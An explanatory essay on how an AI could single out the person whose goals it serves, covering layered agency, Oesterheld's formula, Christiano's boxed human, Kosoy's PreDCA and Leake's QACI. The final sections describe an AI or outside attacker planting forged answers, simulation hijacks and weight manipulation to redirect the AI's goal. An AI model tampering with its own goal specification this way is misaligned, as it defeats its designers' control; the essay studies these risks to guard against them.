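Suppose Mara has had a kidney transplant and takes tablets every day to stop her immune system from attacking the new kidney. She wants to keep the kidney, but her immune system behaves as if its goal were to destroy it. A search for bounded things that behave as if they had goals could pick out either Mara or her immune system, and an AI that served the immune system's goal would throw the tablets away.

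### Every layer is a candidate

*An Anthropic Principle for Formulations of AI Alignment* belongs to a series of essays that starts from the fact that life comes in layers: molecules form cells, cells form people, and people form firms and nations. Someone could state the alignment problem from the standpoint of any layer, and an AI that served one layer well might produce a world that is terrible for the others. Alignment research nearly always chooses individual humans, usually without giving a reason.

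The engineer's point is that "preference" is hard to define without giving humans a special role, not that atoms have preferences like ours. A definition that doesn't mention humans, such as "adjusts its actions to reach an outcome", also includes cells and firms. A definition that excludes cells and firms tends to do so by listing things that people happen to have, such as nervous systems.

Cells, people and firms may all be natural concepts, so a learner may not be able to single out the person just by looking for natural abstractions. Evolution shaped people and people write Python programs, but hardly anyone wants an AI that serves evolution or a Python program, so choosing the first or last link in that chain doesn't help either.

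The series also argues from history. Copernicus moved the Earth from the centre of the universe, and Darwin denied humans a special place among living things. A writer on alignment 150 years ago might have thought it obvious that only their own race counted. If we meet blue aliens who are otherwise much like us, an AI built around humans might ignore them.

That is a reason to think harder about who deserves consideration, but it is a weaker objection to a pointer, because pointing an AI at humans doesn't imply that they matter most. Even if the designers are wrong to care only about humans, the word "human" in their instructions would still refer to humans.

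### Testing a cell, an immune system, a person and a firm

An observer can apply the earlier tests for goals to things smaller and larger than Mara. One test is whether assuming the thing has a goal predicts its behavior better than a mechanical rule does. Another is whether the thing changes what it does when its actions stop having their usual effect.

Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, offer a third test from the philosophy of biology. If a thing could be taken out of its normal surroundings, put back somewhere in them at random, and still keep itself going and reproduce, it is a candidate for having goals. Bourrat and Barron don't try to establish whether it really has any, since that depends on disputed questions about what it takes to represent a goal.

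A human gene fails because it generally wouldn't get copied if it were moved to a random spot in the nucleus. Many cells pass, although a long motor neuron doesn't. Most tissues and organs fail, since even a skin graft dies unless it connects to a blood supply. Organisms pass, and so do many insect colonies, including the honeybee hives that beekeepers routinely move.

This rules out Mara's arm as a candidate in the kitchen, but not her cells. It also works poorly for some people, since a newborn put down at random in a city wouldn't survive long, and neither would a patient who needs a ventilator. Bourrat and Barron accept that the result depends on which surroundings the observer treats as normal.

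Biologists who want to speak of goals more freely use less demanding criteria. *Mind Everywhere* (Levin and Resnik, 2026) requires only persistence, which means continuing toward a goal despite difficulties, and plasticity, which includes reaching it from different starting points. A thermostat qualifies, but a lump of granite doesn't. The paper's examples of agents include cells, people, social groups and corporations.

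They support this with experiments on living tissue. When researchers put planarian flatworms in barium, the worms' heads degenerate. The worms then raise the activity of a handful of genes and grow new heads that tolerate barium. They are unlikely to have met barium in this form before, so a fixed rule for handling it probably doesn't explain how they adapt.

Here is roughly how four candidates do on the three tests. The firm is Mara's employer, which bottles spring water.

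| Candidate | Does a goal predict it better than a mechanical rule? | Does it change course when its actions stop working? | Can it carry on after a move? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White blood cell | Hardly | Only a little | For a time, within a body |
| Immune system | Yes | Yes, over days or weeks | Sometimes, in another body |
| Mara | Yes | Yes, often at once | Yes |
| The firm | Yes | Yes, over months | Usually |

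The white blood cell does worst. It crawls toward chemicals that bacteria give off, and the description "crawl toward the chemical" is about as short as "catch the bacterium". If an experimenter releases the same chemical from a pipette, the cell crawls to the pipette.

The immune system does better. When a virus changes its surface and the old antibodies stop working, the system produces new ones that fit. In a bone-marrow transplant, donor cells dripped into a vein can settle in the marrow and rebuild much of the system without a surgeon connecting anything.

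The immune system's goal is harder to identify. *A Cognitive Computational Model Inspired by the Immune System Response* describes it as an intelligent system that moves the body from an unhealthy state to a healthy one. That goal correctly predicts recovery from flu, but not what happens to Mara's kidney. The goal "remove whatever isn't the body's own" predicts better. The system's boundaries are also unclear. *Minding the gut* argues that military metaphors hide how much the immune system interacts with the nerves, the gut and other parts of the body.

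The firm switches from plastic to glass when plastic becomes expensive, and it would survive a move to the next town if its customers and bank stayed with it. *Announcing the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group* notes that an observer can usually model a company and its employees as agents at the same time. But the firm is less unified than Mara, whose hand reaches for a drink when she is thirsty without needing a reminder. The *Anthropic Principle* essay observes that a chief executive has to keep repeating the company's strategy, and different teams still carry it out differently.

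So at least three of the four pass, and their goals can conflict. Mara's immune system attacks the kidney she wants to keep, and the firm may want her to work on a day she has promised to her partner.

### Agents made of agents

In *Hierarchical Agency*, Kulveit calls a larger agent of this kind a superagent and its parts subagents. Kulveit treats a group as an agent if Dennett's intentional stance is useful for it, and is interested in cases where the stance is useful for both the group and its members.

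Kulveit thinks the mathematics for agents made up of other agents is missing. A good theory would represent a company and its employees with the same kind of mathematical object, let them hold different beliefs, and let each have goals about the other, as when a company wants its staff to be more loyal. Game theory describes relations between players at one level and usually doesn't represent a player that is made up of other players.

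One reader of Kulveit's post sketched a small model in which two players each choose heads, tails or a fair coin toss. A choice counts as intended if some combination of beliefs and wishes would make it better than the other two.

Suppose both players toss a coin. Either could be trying to avoid a match while expecting the other to match any predictable choice. Choosing heads or tails outright would then always lose, and tossing would win half the time, so tossing is that player's only best choice. If the pair were one agent choosing for both, picking the best combination outright would be at least as good as tossing, as with Mara's choice between water and juice. Tossing therefore can't be the pair's only best choice, so in this model there are two agents and no joint one.

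If both players made fixed choices, the pair would pass too, and so would a pair of predictable strangers. The model can rule out some groups, but it can't show that Mara's household is more of an agent than Mara and a man across the city.

Levin and Resnik distinguish levels by the size of the goals an agent can pursue, measured in space and time. A cell regulates conditions close to it, while Mara can save for her retirement. *Stress sharing as cognitive glue for collective intelligences* describes cancer as a condition in which cells treat the rest of the body as external surroundings and their goals shrink accordingly. Goal size gives the AI a way to order the candidates, but the order doesn't naturally stop at Mara, because a firm can plan further ahead than she does, and a state further still.

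An observer who chose the firm would still have to choose how to describe it. *A Phylogeny of Agents* describes a hypothetical company staffed entirely by AIs. An observer might model the company as a market, a system that makes predictions or a single maximiser, and it could count as aligned under one model and misaligned under another.

### Counting every structure

An AI could also avoid the choice by serving everything at once. Oesterheld (2018), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, works out what that would mean. Preference utilitarianism is the view that the best outcome is the one that best satisfies everyone's preferences taken together. Oesterheld starts with physics alone, whereas standard formal versions start with a list of individuals and their utility functions, which score outcomes.

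The setting is a generalised cellular automaton, a set of cells whose values change in steps according to a fixed rule. A structure is any finite set of cells together with their current values. A glider in the Game of Life is a structure, and so are three unrelated cells far apart on the grid. A utility function u assigns a number to a whole history h of the world.

Nothing in such a world has an intention written on it. Oesterheld therefore treats "u is this structure's goal" as equivalent to "something that wanted to maximise u chose this structure". Bayes' rule can then give the probability of a goal:

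$$P(u \mid str@i) = \frac{P(str@i \mid u)\,P(u)}{P(str@i)}.$$

Here str@i is the event that the structure exists at step i. P(str@i | u) is the probability that a roughly rational chooser who wanted u would pick this structure, and P(u) is the goal's prior probability. The welfare of one structure is the average of all possible utility functions, weighted by these probabilities. The total adds up the welfare of every structure at every step:

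$$\sum_i \sum_{str@i} \sum_u P(u \mid str@i)\,u(h).$$

The formula has no special terms for humans or agents, so even three unrelated cells get a term of their own. Oesterheld relies on such structures to drop out because their probability should fall on *constant* utility functions, which give every history the same score and so shouldn't affect which history is best.

As an invented example, suppose 1,000 arrangements could fill a certain region, and two of them are good at getting water. Suppose also that the only possible goals are indifference, more disorder, and water. Something indifferent picks among all 1,000 at random. So does something that wants more disorder, because disorder rises equally whichever it picks. Something that wants water picks one of the two good arrangements.

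| Goal | Prior | After seeing a good arrangement | After seeing any other arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't care | 90% | 15% | 91% |
| Wants more disorder | 9% | 1.5% | 9% |
| Wants water | 1% | 83% | 0% |

The good arrangement raises the probability of "wants water" from 1% to 83%, because so few arrangements would have served that goal. Rising disorder is not evidence of a wish for disorder, since disorder would have risen anyway. Oesterheld gives the same reason for not attributing a wish for entropy to everything in the universe.

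But the meaningless arrangement still has a 9% weight on wanting disorder, because the evidence can't distinguish that goal from not caring. If the world holds 1,000 meaningless structures for every one that seeks water, disorder gets a total weight of about 91 and water gets 0.83. An equal prior weight on wanting *less* disorder could cancel this out, but a simplicity prior won't usually give a goal and its opposite exactly equal weights.

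The sum can also give smaller agents more weight, because more structures contain them. In a grid of 20 cells, an agent made of five cells lies inside 2¹⁵, or 32,768, different sets of cells, while an agent made of ten lies inside only 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If the other cells make no difference to either goal, the sum counts the smaller agent 32 times as heavily. The same effect would give Mara's cells more weight than Mara. Oesterheld warns that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the comparison, and says the formula is too hard to compute for anyone to check easily.

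So the priors determine whose preferences count, which other theories settle with a list of beneficiaries. If P(u) favours very simple goals, structures like thermostats may count for a lot. P(str@i | u) depends on a theory of rational choice, which is still disputed. The scale of each utility function also matters. Oesterheld points out that u and 2u describe the same preferences, but 2u counts twice as much in the sum.

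Someone also has to choose the zero point. If not caring about water scores 0, a satisfied thirst 1 and an unsatisfied thirst 0, the AI can raise the total by filling the world with things that want water and have it, and adding thirsty ones doesn't lower the total. If an unsatisfied thirst scores −1, adding thirsty ones does lower it. Mara behaves the same way on either scale, so her behaviour can't settle which one to use.

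niplav (2023) gives a more extreme case of the same problem. Something might have the preference that as many physical copies of that preference as possible should exist. A theory that counts the preferences of future beings could then recommend filling the universe with them.

Oesterheld presents the formula as a first step that others may revise or discard. The designers wanted the AI to help Mara, but under this formula the AI would weigh what she wants against the preferences it attributes to her immune system and to everything else in the room.

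### Leaving people out of the specification

The essay series that raised the problem of layers also gives an engineering reason for not putting humans at the centre of an AI's goal. In formal verification, engineers write a precise specification and prove that a program meets it. The proof is only as good as the specification, and a complicated specification usually leads to a complicated program and a complicated proof. If the specification contains N concerns and each can affect every other, the proof may need to cover about N² cases, or 10,000 for 100 concerns. Humans are about the worst thing to put in a specification, because evolution never selected them for being easy to describe in code.

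Engineers can address this by proving a whole stack of layers correct together. As *Abstraction Boundaries and Bubbles of Legibility* explains, people then have to trust only the top and bottom specifications, because a mistake in a middle layer either breaks the proof or doesn't matter. For example, if engineers verify a compiler together with the program it translates, users no longer have to trust the definition of the programming language. An AI might similarly build detailed models of people as a middle layer and prove that the models help it reach some simpler goal at the top.

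One weakness of the comparison is that, in alignment, users care about people. A programming language can drop out of the specification because users care about what the program does, not about the language. Proving that a model of people is useful for some other goal doesn't show that the people will be better off, since a swindler also has a useful model of people. *Abstraction Boundaries* keeps human requests at the outer edge of its automated factories, and acknowledges that someone still has to describe human concerns properly there.

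The *Anthropic Principle* essay proposes a top-level rule that doesn't mention humans. The AI should look for units that do a lot of well-integrated computing and whose parts work toward common ends, and always pick the largest such unit in the neighbourhood. A minimum amount of computing excludes cells. Picking the largest unit stops the AI from treating the two halves of Mara's brain as two people. The rule is meant to exclude firms because they are too poorly integrated.

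The essay tries to justify the minimum independently, because it may look chosen to fit humans. Evolution works slowly, so the first society able to design self-improving AI will probably be made up of individuals only just capable enough to do it together. Any species that faces the alignment problem should therefore have individuals of roughly that capacity. This is hard to check because we know of only one such species.

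By the essay's own admission, the rule might miss young children and might pick out a supercomputer. The second error seems more serious. In the essay's account, the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and the Frontier supercomputer about 10¹⁸, and a data centre can work for a single owner with fewer internal conflicts than a group of people. An AI running on such a machine and looking for the largest well-integrated unit nearby might pick itself instead of a person.

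### What could break the tie?

Many people would first use consciousness to distinguish the person from their cells or their society. Mara feels thirsty, and most people doubt that her immune system or her employer feels anything. But a dog can probably feel thirsty too, so consciousness wouldn't single out humans. There is also no agreed way to detect it in an atom-level model. Levin and Resnik say they have no clear view of how or why it arises, and Oesterheld finds it, like personhood and being alive, very hard to define as a yes-or-no property of a physical system.

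Language separates the levels more clearly. Telling Mara that the glass holds vinegar will change what she does, but no one can explain to her immune system that the kidney is a gift. Levin and Resnik use this as a practical guide, suggesting that an observer has probably found the right level of description when a small input produces a large, organised result. Producing the same change in Mara by steering her cells one at a time would take enormous effort.

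Firms also use language in contracts and press releases, and a letter from a court can change what a firm does. But a person usually wrote each document or set up the system that wrote it, so an AI that traced a firm's words to their source would often arrive at a person. Using language as the criterion would still exclude babies and include chatbots.

If the AI serves the strongest optimiser, meaning whichever candidate pursues its goals most effectively, it will often choose a large firm over Mara, and it may choose a powerful AI over both. Evolution is also a candidate, because it produced all the others. niplav thinks evolution is arguably enough like an agent to qualify, but sees no duty to spend a significant share of our resources on storing large amounts of DNA.

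The designers' concept of a human helps a learner tell whether the pointer refers to cells, persons or societies, because it was a concept of something the size of Mara. The fact that persons wrote the pointer doesn't settle this by itself, since cells moved the designers' fingers and a firm may have paid their salaries.

Wentworth has defended this idea against a critic who argued that a body can be modelled as wanting different things at different levels, so "human values" has no single meaning. Wentworth agreed that a body can be modelled this way but rejected the conclusion. If a programmer writes a utility function into a robot, someone studying the robot's circuits might attribute one goal to it, and someone studying its machine code might attribute another. The programmer's phrase "the utility function I wrote into the robot" is still unambiguous, because the programmer's picture of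 the world determines which level it refers to.

The robot is an easier case than Mara in one respect, because the programmer put its function in a known place and nobody did that for her wants. The example supports a narrower conclusion, that "the human" can refer to a definite level of description even if physics favours none. To use that fact, the kitchen AI would have to know how its designers pictured the world, but its model represents the designers as atoms too.

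## Can an identifying description single out the right person?

The designers could try to replace the word "human" with a description, based on their own picture of the world, that fits Mara and nothing else in the kitchen. It would have to be precise enough for a machine that models only atoms. Philosophers of language worked on a version of this task decades before anyone wanted a computer to do it.

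### "Gavagai"

In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist among people whose language no outsider knows. A rabbit runs past and someone says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but the word could also mean "undetached rabbit part" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit", because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts and its present stage. Asking whether this is the same gavagai as before doesn't help until the linguist can tell the local phrase for "the same as" from the one for "part of the same animal as". Quine concluded that any of these translations could fit everything the speakers say if the linguist adjusted the translations of other words to match.

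The difference would matter for an AI. If "Mara" referred only to a stage of Mara, the AI might borrow heavily in her name to give her a wonderful afternoon, because the loan would be repaid by a later stage, who is strictly speaking someone else.

The philosopher Gareth Evans replied in 1975 that a translation must also work when words are combined. If "gavagai" meant a rabbit part, people should accept "white gavagai" for a brown rabbit with a white tail, and presumably they don't. A defender of Quine can retranslate "white" as "part of something white all over", then do the same for every other adjective. Each change makes the dictionary longer, which is a reason to prefer "rabbit" only for someone who already prefers short dictionaries. For a machine that starts from atoms, the shortest dictionary may be different. Children quickly take words to refer to whole animals and people, but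 such a machine may lack whatever inclines them to do so.

Another approach relies on a causal link. In lectures in 1970, Saul Kripke argued that a name refers to whoever first received it, through a chain of speakers who each picked it up from someone else. Many people know only one thing about Kurt Gödel, that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. If he had stolen the proof from an unknown man called Schmidt, those people would still be talking about Gödel when they used his name. A causal link avoids the problem that a description can pick out the wrong person when it is false of the right one. A camera pointed at Mara provides such a link, because light travels from her to the sensor and produces the images that the designers label "her".

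But a causal chain that starts from Mara also starts from her skin, the atoms in her skin and this minute of her life. Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny call this the qua problem in *Language and Reality* (1987), after the Latin word for "as". Something has to determine whether the label names Mara as a person, a body or a collection of atoms. Their solution combines a description with a causal link. Whoever gives the name must think of its bearer as some general kind of thing, such as an animal, and the link then determines which animal. If Mara turned out to be a hologram, the naming would fail because there would be no animal to name.

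So the description specifies a kind of thing, and a kind comes with rules for counting and tracking its members. If the kind is "person", there are two people in the kitchen, and the one who wakes up tomorrow is the one who went to bed. A causal link alone doesn't provide such rules. But if the AI learned the word "person" through another causal link, from pictures of people, then what that word refers to is also unsettled. A proposal for AI can avoid this problem only if its description uses terms that are already well defined for a machine that starts from physics. Three proposals look for such terms in mathematics.

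### The person in the box

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, proposed a goal that someone could in principle write as a formula. Christiano believed it was the first precise goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but didn't think it was an adequate way to control AI.

A person sits in a closed box while instruments record everything that reaches the person and everything they do in response. The formula defines the person as the shortest program that turns those inputs into those outputs. The AI can reason about what this program would do with inputs that the real person never received. Those inputs could represent a good place to think, with a computer and plenty of time, and the person could finish by writing down what the AI should aim for.

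This avoids several difficulties. The walls of the box serve as the boundary, so nobody has to find Mara among the atoms. The AI asks the program for a goal, so nobody has to study the program to separate her wants from her mistakes, which the planner-reward result shows is so hard. More data also helps, because a model of a brain with a few wrong connections will soon make predictions that contradict the record, and it can then be ruled out.

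The weak point is asking for the simplest specification of a person's behaviour. *Hazards for formal specifications* (Christiano, 2011) raises the concern that a deterministic universe may have a very short description. The simplest specification would then consist mostly of that description and would isolate nothing about the person.

Some rough numbers show how this could happen. The observable universe is about 10^27 metres across and 4 × 10^17 seconds old, so picking out one cubic millimetre and one millisecond of it takes only about 370 bits. Suppose the laws of physics, the starting state and instructions for reading Mara's outputs from the atoms take a million bits. A self-contained model of Mara would need her memories, vocabulary and habits, so suppose it takes a billion. The physics program would then be a thousandth as long, and a simplicity prior would overwhelmingly favour it.

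The physics program would reproduce the record perfectly but be useless for finding out how Mara would answer a different message. Suppose the ninth message into the box was "What would you like for lunch?" and Mara typed "soup". The program doesn't need to use its inputs, because the history of the universe already fixes what she typed. If the AI changes the ninth message to "What should the AI aim for?", the program still prints "soup".

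The obvious remedy is to penalise computing time as well as length. A common penalty adds one bit each time the running time doubles. The physicist Seth Lloyd estimated in 2002 that the universe can have performed at most about 10^120 operations since the Big Bang, and this penalty would add only about 400 bits for that many. A steeper penalty might add one bit for every billion operations. The table compares the two penalties, assuming that the record covers one day and fills 10 billion bits, and that running the model of Mara takes 10^15 operations a second.

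| Program | Length in bits | With one bit per doubling of time | With one bit per billion operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print the record word for word | 10 billion | 10 billion | 10 billion |
| Model of Mara | 1 billion | 1 billion | 87 billion |
| Physics plus a location | 1 million | 1 million | About 10^111 |

The physics program scores best under the gentle penalty, and the printed record does under the steep one. With a penalty of one bit per *trillion* operations, the model of Mara would score best, but the designers would be choosing that penalty to get the answer they already wanted. The result also depends on whether physics is deterministic. If it involves chance, the physics program must list the random outcomes that made Mara who she is, and that list could be as long as a model of her.

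Christiano also considers the possibility that the shortest program fitting the record describes another universe, whose inhabitants simulate the box and can control its output. They could copy Mara faithfully throughout the record and then give answers that suit themselves. If their program were even slightly shorter than the intended one, it would start with better odds, and the record couldn't change those odds because both programs fit it exactly. Nobody has shown that such a program exists. A person who knew that others were using their behaviour as a definition would also have a reason to shape it. Different measures of complexity might deal with some of these hazards, but apparently none deals with them all.

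### Which programs does the kitchen run?

Vanessa Kosoy's proposal, Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance (PreDCA), identifies the user without a box. The AI looks for the programs that the physical world is running, works out which of them are agents, and picks its user from among the agents that could have prevented the AI from existing.

It rests on a theory that Kosoy and Appel set out in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*. The "infra-Bayesian" part deals with an AI that is too small to hold an exact model of the world. In a 2022 episode of the AXRP podcast, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy described it as a way to analyse learning when the true environment may not be among the learner's hypotheses. A standard Bayesian agent has one probability distribution over what might be true, while an infra-Bayesian agent has a set of them. It treats none as more likely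 than another and chooses the action with the best worst-case expected result across the set.

The "physicalism" part has the AI describe the world in the language of physics instead of in terms of its own inputs, such as a camera's pixels. Ogren (2025), in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, explains why this matters. An agent that describes everything in terms of its own inputs needs only a short description for the hypothesis that a constant of physics will double if every pixel turns the same colour, so it gives this absurd idea too much weight. In the language of physics, the pixels of one particular camera take a long description, so a physicalist agent gives the idea very little weight.

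To decide whether the kitchen is running a program, the AI asks whether the physical world would be different if the program's output were different. Take a program that receives the sight of a glass and returns either "reach" or "wait". Leaving out probabilities, write Γ for the set of possible outputs and Ξ for the pairs of output and physical history that the AI's hypothesis allows. For a history φ, the outputs compatible with it are

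$$\alpha(\varphi) = \{\gamma \in \Gamma : (\gamma, \varphi) \in \Xi\}.$$

The program is running if this set has just one member. Suppose that in φ Mara's hand ends up on the glass.

| What the AI's hypothesis allows | Outputs compatible with φ | Is the program running? |
|---|---|---|
| The hand reaches the glass only if the output is "reach" | "reach" | Yes |
| The hand reaches the glass whatever the output is | "reach", "wait" | No |

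This notion of running a program is broad. In Ogren's example, 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid count as running the calculation 7 × 9, so a tiled floor could also qualify. But the test doesn't require anyone to label the atoms, which is an advance on methods that begin with someone marking a system's inputs and outputs.

The original version of the theory had a serious flaw. In the second row of the table, its rule also allowed the smaller sets containing only "reach" or only "wait", and either counts as the program running. More generally, the rule could never exclude the possibility that every program was running. An agent that prepares for the worst case would have no reason to stop a program that simulates suffering, because its worst case would include that program whatever the agent did. This restriction is known as the monotonicity requirement, and Kosoy and Appel had discussed it at length.

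Ogren removes it by keeping only the largest compatible sets and whatever else consistency requires. He credits Kosoy with the mathematics. The AI can then conclude that a program isn't running. That seems important for PreDCA, which requires considering worlds in which the AI itself never runs.

The repair has an odd side effect. If the AI has no idea how the program's output relates to the hand, its hypothesis has to allow every combination, and under the new rule the AI confidently concludes that the program isn't running. If it learns only that the output is "reach", it concludes instead that the program is running, even though it has learned nothing about the hand. Ogren also notes that nobody has proved that an agent built on this theory would learn well from experience, or that the new rule is the only reasonable one.

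### From programs to a user

The kitchen runs a great many programs. The next step in PreDCA is to score how much like an agent each one is. For a program H and a possible goal U, the score starts from how hard it would be to do as well by luck:

$$g(H \mid U) = -\log_2 \Pr_{\pi \sim \xi}\left[\,U(\pi) \ge U(\pi_H)\,\right].$$

Here π_H is what H does in every situation, and π is a policy drawn at random from a prior ξ. If one random policy in 1,024 does at least as well as H, then g is 10 bits. The score then subtracts K(U), the length of the shortest description of the goal. With invented numbers, the scores for Mara's program might look like this.

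| Possible goal | Random policies that do at least as well | g | K(U) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get a drink | 1 in 2^60 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| Avoid getting a drink | Nearly all | 0 | 21 | −21 |
| Move exactly as Mara moves | 1 in 2^1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| No preference | All | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The formula selects "get a drink". It excludes the reversed goal because it relies on the assumption that agents do better than chance at what they want, a normative assumption that a learner can't get from behaviour. It excludes the goal "move exactly as Mara moves" only if ξ gives simpler policies higher probability. If ξ gave every policy the same probability, matching Mara's response to every possible situation would be so unlikely that g would far exceed the length of any description of her brain. One reader of the proposal raised this objection, and the choice of ξ largely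 answers it.

A high score doesn't show that a program belongs to a person rather than to a part of her or a group she belongs to. Mara's immune system and her household also run programs, and the household's might score higher than hers. PreDCA therefore narrows the candidates in other ways.

It first looks for *precursors*, agents that could have followed a policy under which the AI's program would never have run. Mara is a precursor because she could have left the switch alone. Her cat might be one too, since it could have chewed through the power cable, and so might distant aliens, since they could have invaded Earth long ago. An agent that exists only because of something the AI did can't be a precursor, so the AI can't create a user who is easy to please.

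The test can't be applied directly if the AI's hypothesis already implies that Mara switched it on, because supposing that she didn't would contradict the hypothesis, and the AI couldn't work out what would follow. Kosoy suggests loosening the hypothesis until it leaves Mara's choice open, then applying the test. Kosoy also lists gaps in the definition of a precursor among the main weaknesses of the whole approach.

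The AI then has to find its user among the precursors, and one method is to look for the one causally closest to it. Suppose the AI prints a random letter of the alphabet on a screen. Mara reads it and receives nearly all of its 4.7 bits of information within a fraction of a second. Her partner in the next room may hear her laugh, which carries much less information, and the aliens will learn nothing for years. The same test can run in the other direction, from Mara's actions to the AI's sensors, though the sensors can't pick up every signal from her brain. The user is roughly the precursor for whom the round trip is quickest and carries the most information.

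Closeness separates Mara from her partner well, but not from her own parts. Her visual system gets all 4.7 bits slightly before she can act on them, so if it scores as an agent, it is at least as close to the AI as she is. The designers would have to add a rough model of what a human is, perhaps from neuroscience, and typical values for how capable humans are and how much computing their brains do. A classifier built from these would then have to solve the qua problem. Kosoy says there is no concrete plan yet for a good enough classifier, because it needs knowledge from outside computer science.

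Once the AI has found Mara, it works out her goal from the program that was running before the AI existed. Drugging her or taking her apart later would not change the goal it is supposed to serve, so the AI lacks the usual reason to tamper with her. But if Mara decides next year to move to the coast, the AI will help her only if the earlier Mara wanted her later wishes to count. Kosoy also acknowledges that once the AI is confident it has the right user and goal, it will defer to her only as far as that goal requires.

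If several humans qualify, the AI has to combine their goals. Kosoy suggests putting the goals on a common scale or holding a kind of vote among hypotheses, with each hypothesis weighted by its prior probability.

### What if a simulator is the nearest precursor?

An AI that prefers short hypotheses may take seriously the idea that it lives in a simulation, a problem that could also arise with the boxed-human formula. Whoever runs the simulation could have stopped it, so they count as a precursor. An AI that believed this might serve the simulator and treat Mara as just part of the simulated environment.

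PreDCA's first defence is to discard any hypothesis with a precursor that is clearly not a human, an animal or an earlier AI. This defence also depends on the classifier, and a simulator might make a hostile agent pass as the user.

Kosoy hopes for a stronger defence from a theorem not yet proved. She conjectures that if Mara and the AI share one physical world, can each see what the other sees, and start from similar assumptions, they will reach similar beliefs. A simulation detailed enough to fool the AI forever would have to contain a detailed Mara, so she should find the simulation hypothesis about as plausible as the AI does. The AI would then settle only on hypotheses that Mara could also accept, and in those hypotheses she is its user.

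The conjecture may also require Mara and the AI to have similar goals. If so, it would be close to circular, because its guarantee that the AI adopts her goals would hold only if the AI already had similar ones. A simulator might also need only a crude copy of Mara that leaves out the reasoning the argument depends on.

A reader also suggested that something hostile could arise in the procedure that updates the AI's hypotheses without ever appearing in a hypothesis. Kosoy answered that the AI would use a learning algorithm with a mathematical guarantee, or at least a strong conjecture, that it converges on the right hypothesis. That would answer the objection, but large neural networks have no such guarantee.

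### A file as a coordinate

Tamsin Leake took from PreDCA the idea of relying on a person from before the AI's launch. Leake's proposal, QACI ("question-answer counterfactual interval"), looks for a computer file, because a file is easier to find than a person.

Suppose Mara agrees to be the person who answers. The arrangement works as follows.

1. Her computer generates several gigabytes of random data and saves them as a file, which serves as the "question".
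2. She opens the file. In reality it contains noise, so she has nothing to answer.
3. If the file had contained a real question, she would have spent about a week on it and saved an answer with a special signature.
4. Later, the designers launch an AI whose goal is a formula. The formula refers to the answer Mara would have saved if the file had contained, for example, a request for a good way to score the AI's possible actions.

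The AI can't calculate the formula exactly, since that would mean running whole universes, so it has to make good guesses about the result. *The formal goal is a pointer* defends this kind of plan against the objection that the calculation is impossible. It argues that nobody needs to know human values to point to them strongly, and that a sufficiently capable AI will learn a great deal about them anyway.

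The formula has to find the file in a complete description of the physical world. In the formal version by Leake and Persson, a "location" consists of two programs. One, f, takes a state of the world ω and splits it into the file b and everything else, τ. The other, g, puts the world back together. They must also work for every other file b′ of the same length:

$$f(\omega) = (b, \tau) \quad\text{and}\quad f(g(b', \tau)) = (b', \tau) \ \text{ for every } b'.$$

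This rules out an f that contains its own copy of the file, because the copy would still give b after g had written b′. The randomness of the file prevents accidental matches. Even if the universe had written 10^120 bits since the Big Bang, the chance of finding a particular random string of 500 bits among them would be about 1 in 2^100, as long as the formula read them all in one fixed way. A file of several gigabytes is far longer, so an accidental match is even less likely.

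Many pairs of programs will satisfy the two equations, so each pair gets a weight. A pair gets more weight if its programs are shorter and faster, and if the altered world shares most of its past with the real one, so that changing the question doesn't also change who Mara is. If the original random bits came from a quantum process, the altered world might be another branch of the same physical history, in which the bits came out differently.

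Leake and Persson add two very large collections of data to help the formula find the right world. The collections might include a copy of Wikipedia, the AI's code and a language model. The designers would create one collection before the question file and the other after it but before launching the AI, so that the question file has to fall between the two in time.

A week is a short time to describe what an AI should aim for, but Mara can answer that she should be asked the question again in another hypothetical week, with her notes from the first. Each hypothetical week can start from the results of the previous week or of several others. Using several also protects against accidents, because if a truck hits her in one version of the week, the others can continue without her answer from that one.

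In this set-up, Mara could tell which situation she was in. The chance that random data would begin with a particular 100-character English sentence is about 1 in 2^800. If she opened the file and found such a sentence, she would have excellent reason to think that she existed only in an AI's calculation. Leake expects a suitable person to take this calmly and get on with the answer, and the designers would also have to be right about that.

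The hypothetical Mara can also write a formula that refers to her own answer, such as "one plus whatever number I give", which no number satisfies. A reader pointed out that the logician Alfred Tarski showed that no rich enough formal language can define truth for all its own sentences, so the designers would have to restrict what her answers can refer to.

### When the coordinate lands in the wrong place

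Mara's computer may hold one copy of the file on its drive, another in working memory and a third in last night's backup. If the formula changes only the backup, she never sees the new question. The formula might also match random matter that happens to decode into something like a file.

Leake calls errors of this kind naive and hopes they will average out. Unreadable answers drop out because they don't evaluate to a scoring rule, and the rest should favour no action in particular. Suppose the AI is choosing between actions A and B. Correct locations have 40% of the weight and score A at 0.9 and B at 0.2, while the other 60% comes from random rules that average 0.5 for both. A then gets 0.66 and B gets 0.38, so the errors don't change the decision.

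Deliberate errors are worse, because whoever causes them can choose the scores. If an attacker gains control of half of that 60% and gives 0 to A and 1 to B, the totals become 0.51 and 0.53. The AI now chooses B, although the attacker has less weight than Mara.

The attacker might be a distant civilisation or a later AI, including the one trying to satisfy the formula. It could fill its surroundings with fake answers that are easy to find. The formula gives less weight to later times, but the weight falls only with the square of the number of computing steps. A fake that appears after twice as many steps as Mara's answer has a quarter of its weight, so 10,000 such fakes would together outweigh her answer by 2,500 to 1.

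Leake and Persson therefore make each pair of programs use only the matching world-states that are closest in time. Mara answers within a week, before the AI exists, so a pair that can read her answer won't use any later forgeries by the AI. They also require a signature that people can produce and the AI can't, such as one that takes a quantum computer to calculate when the AI has only a classical one. This assumes that the designers can keep a very capable AI from getting the signature in some other way.

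Neither rule fully solves the problem. An attacker might produce answers that a short program can read even though the same program can't read Mara's, and a very old civilisation needn't wait for her to finish. Leake and Persson suggest replacing the average with a bargaining rule designed to resist threats. A reader proposed drawing one hypothesis at random and following it. If hostile hypotheses had 5% of the weight, they would control the outcome 5% of the time and have no influence otherwise. That limits how often things go wrong, but 5% is a large risk for an AI that acts on the whole world.

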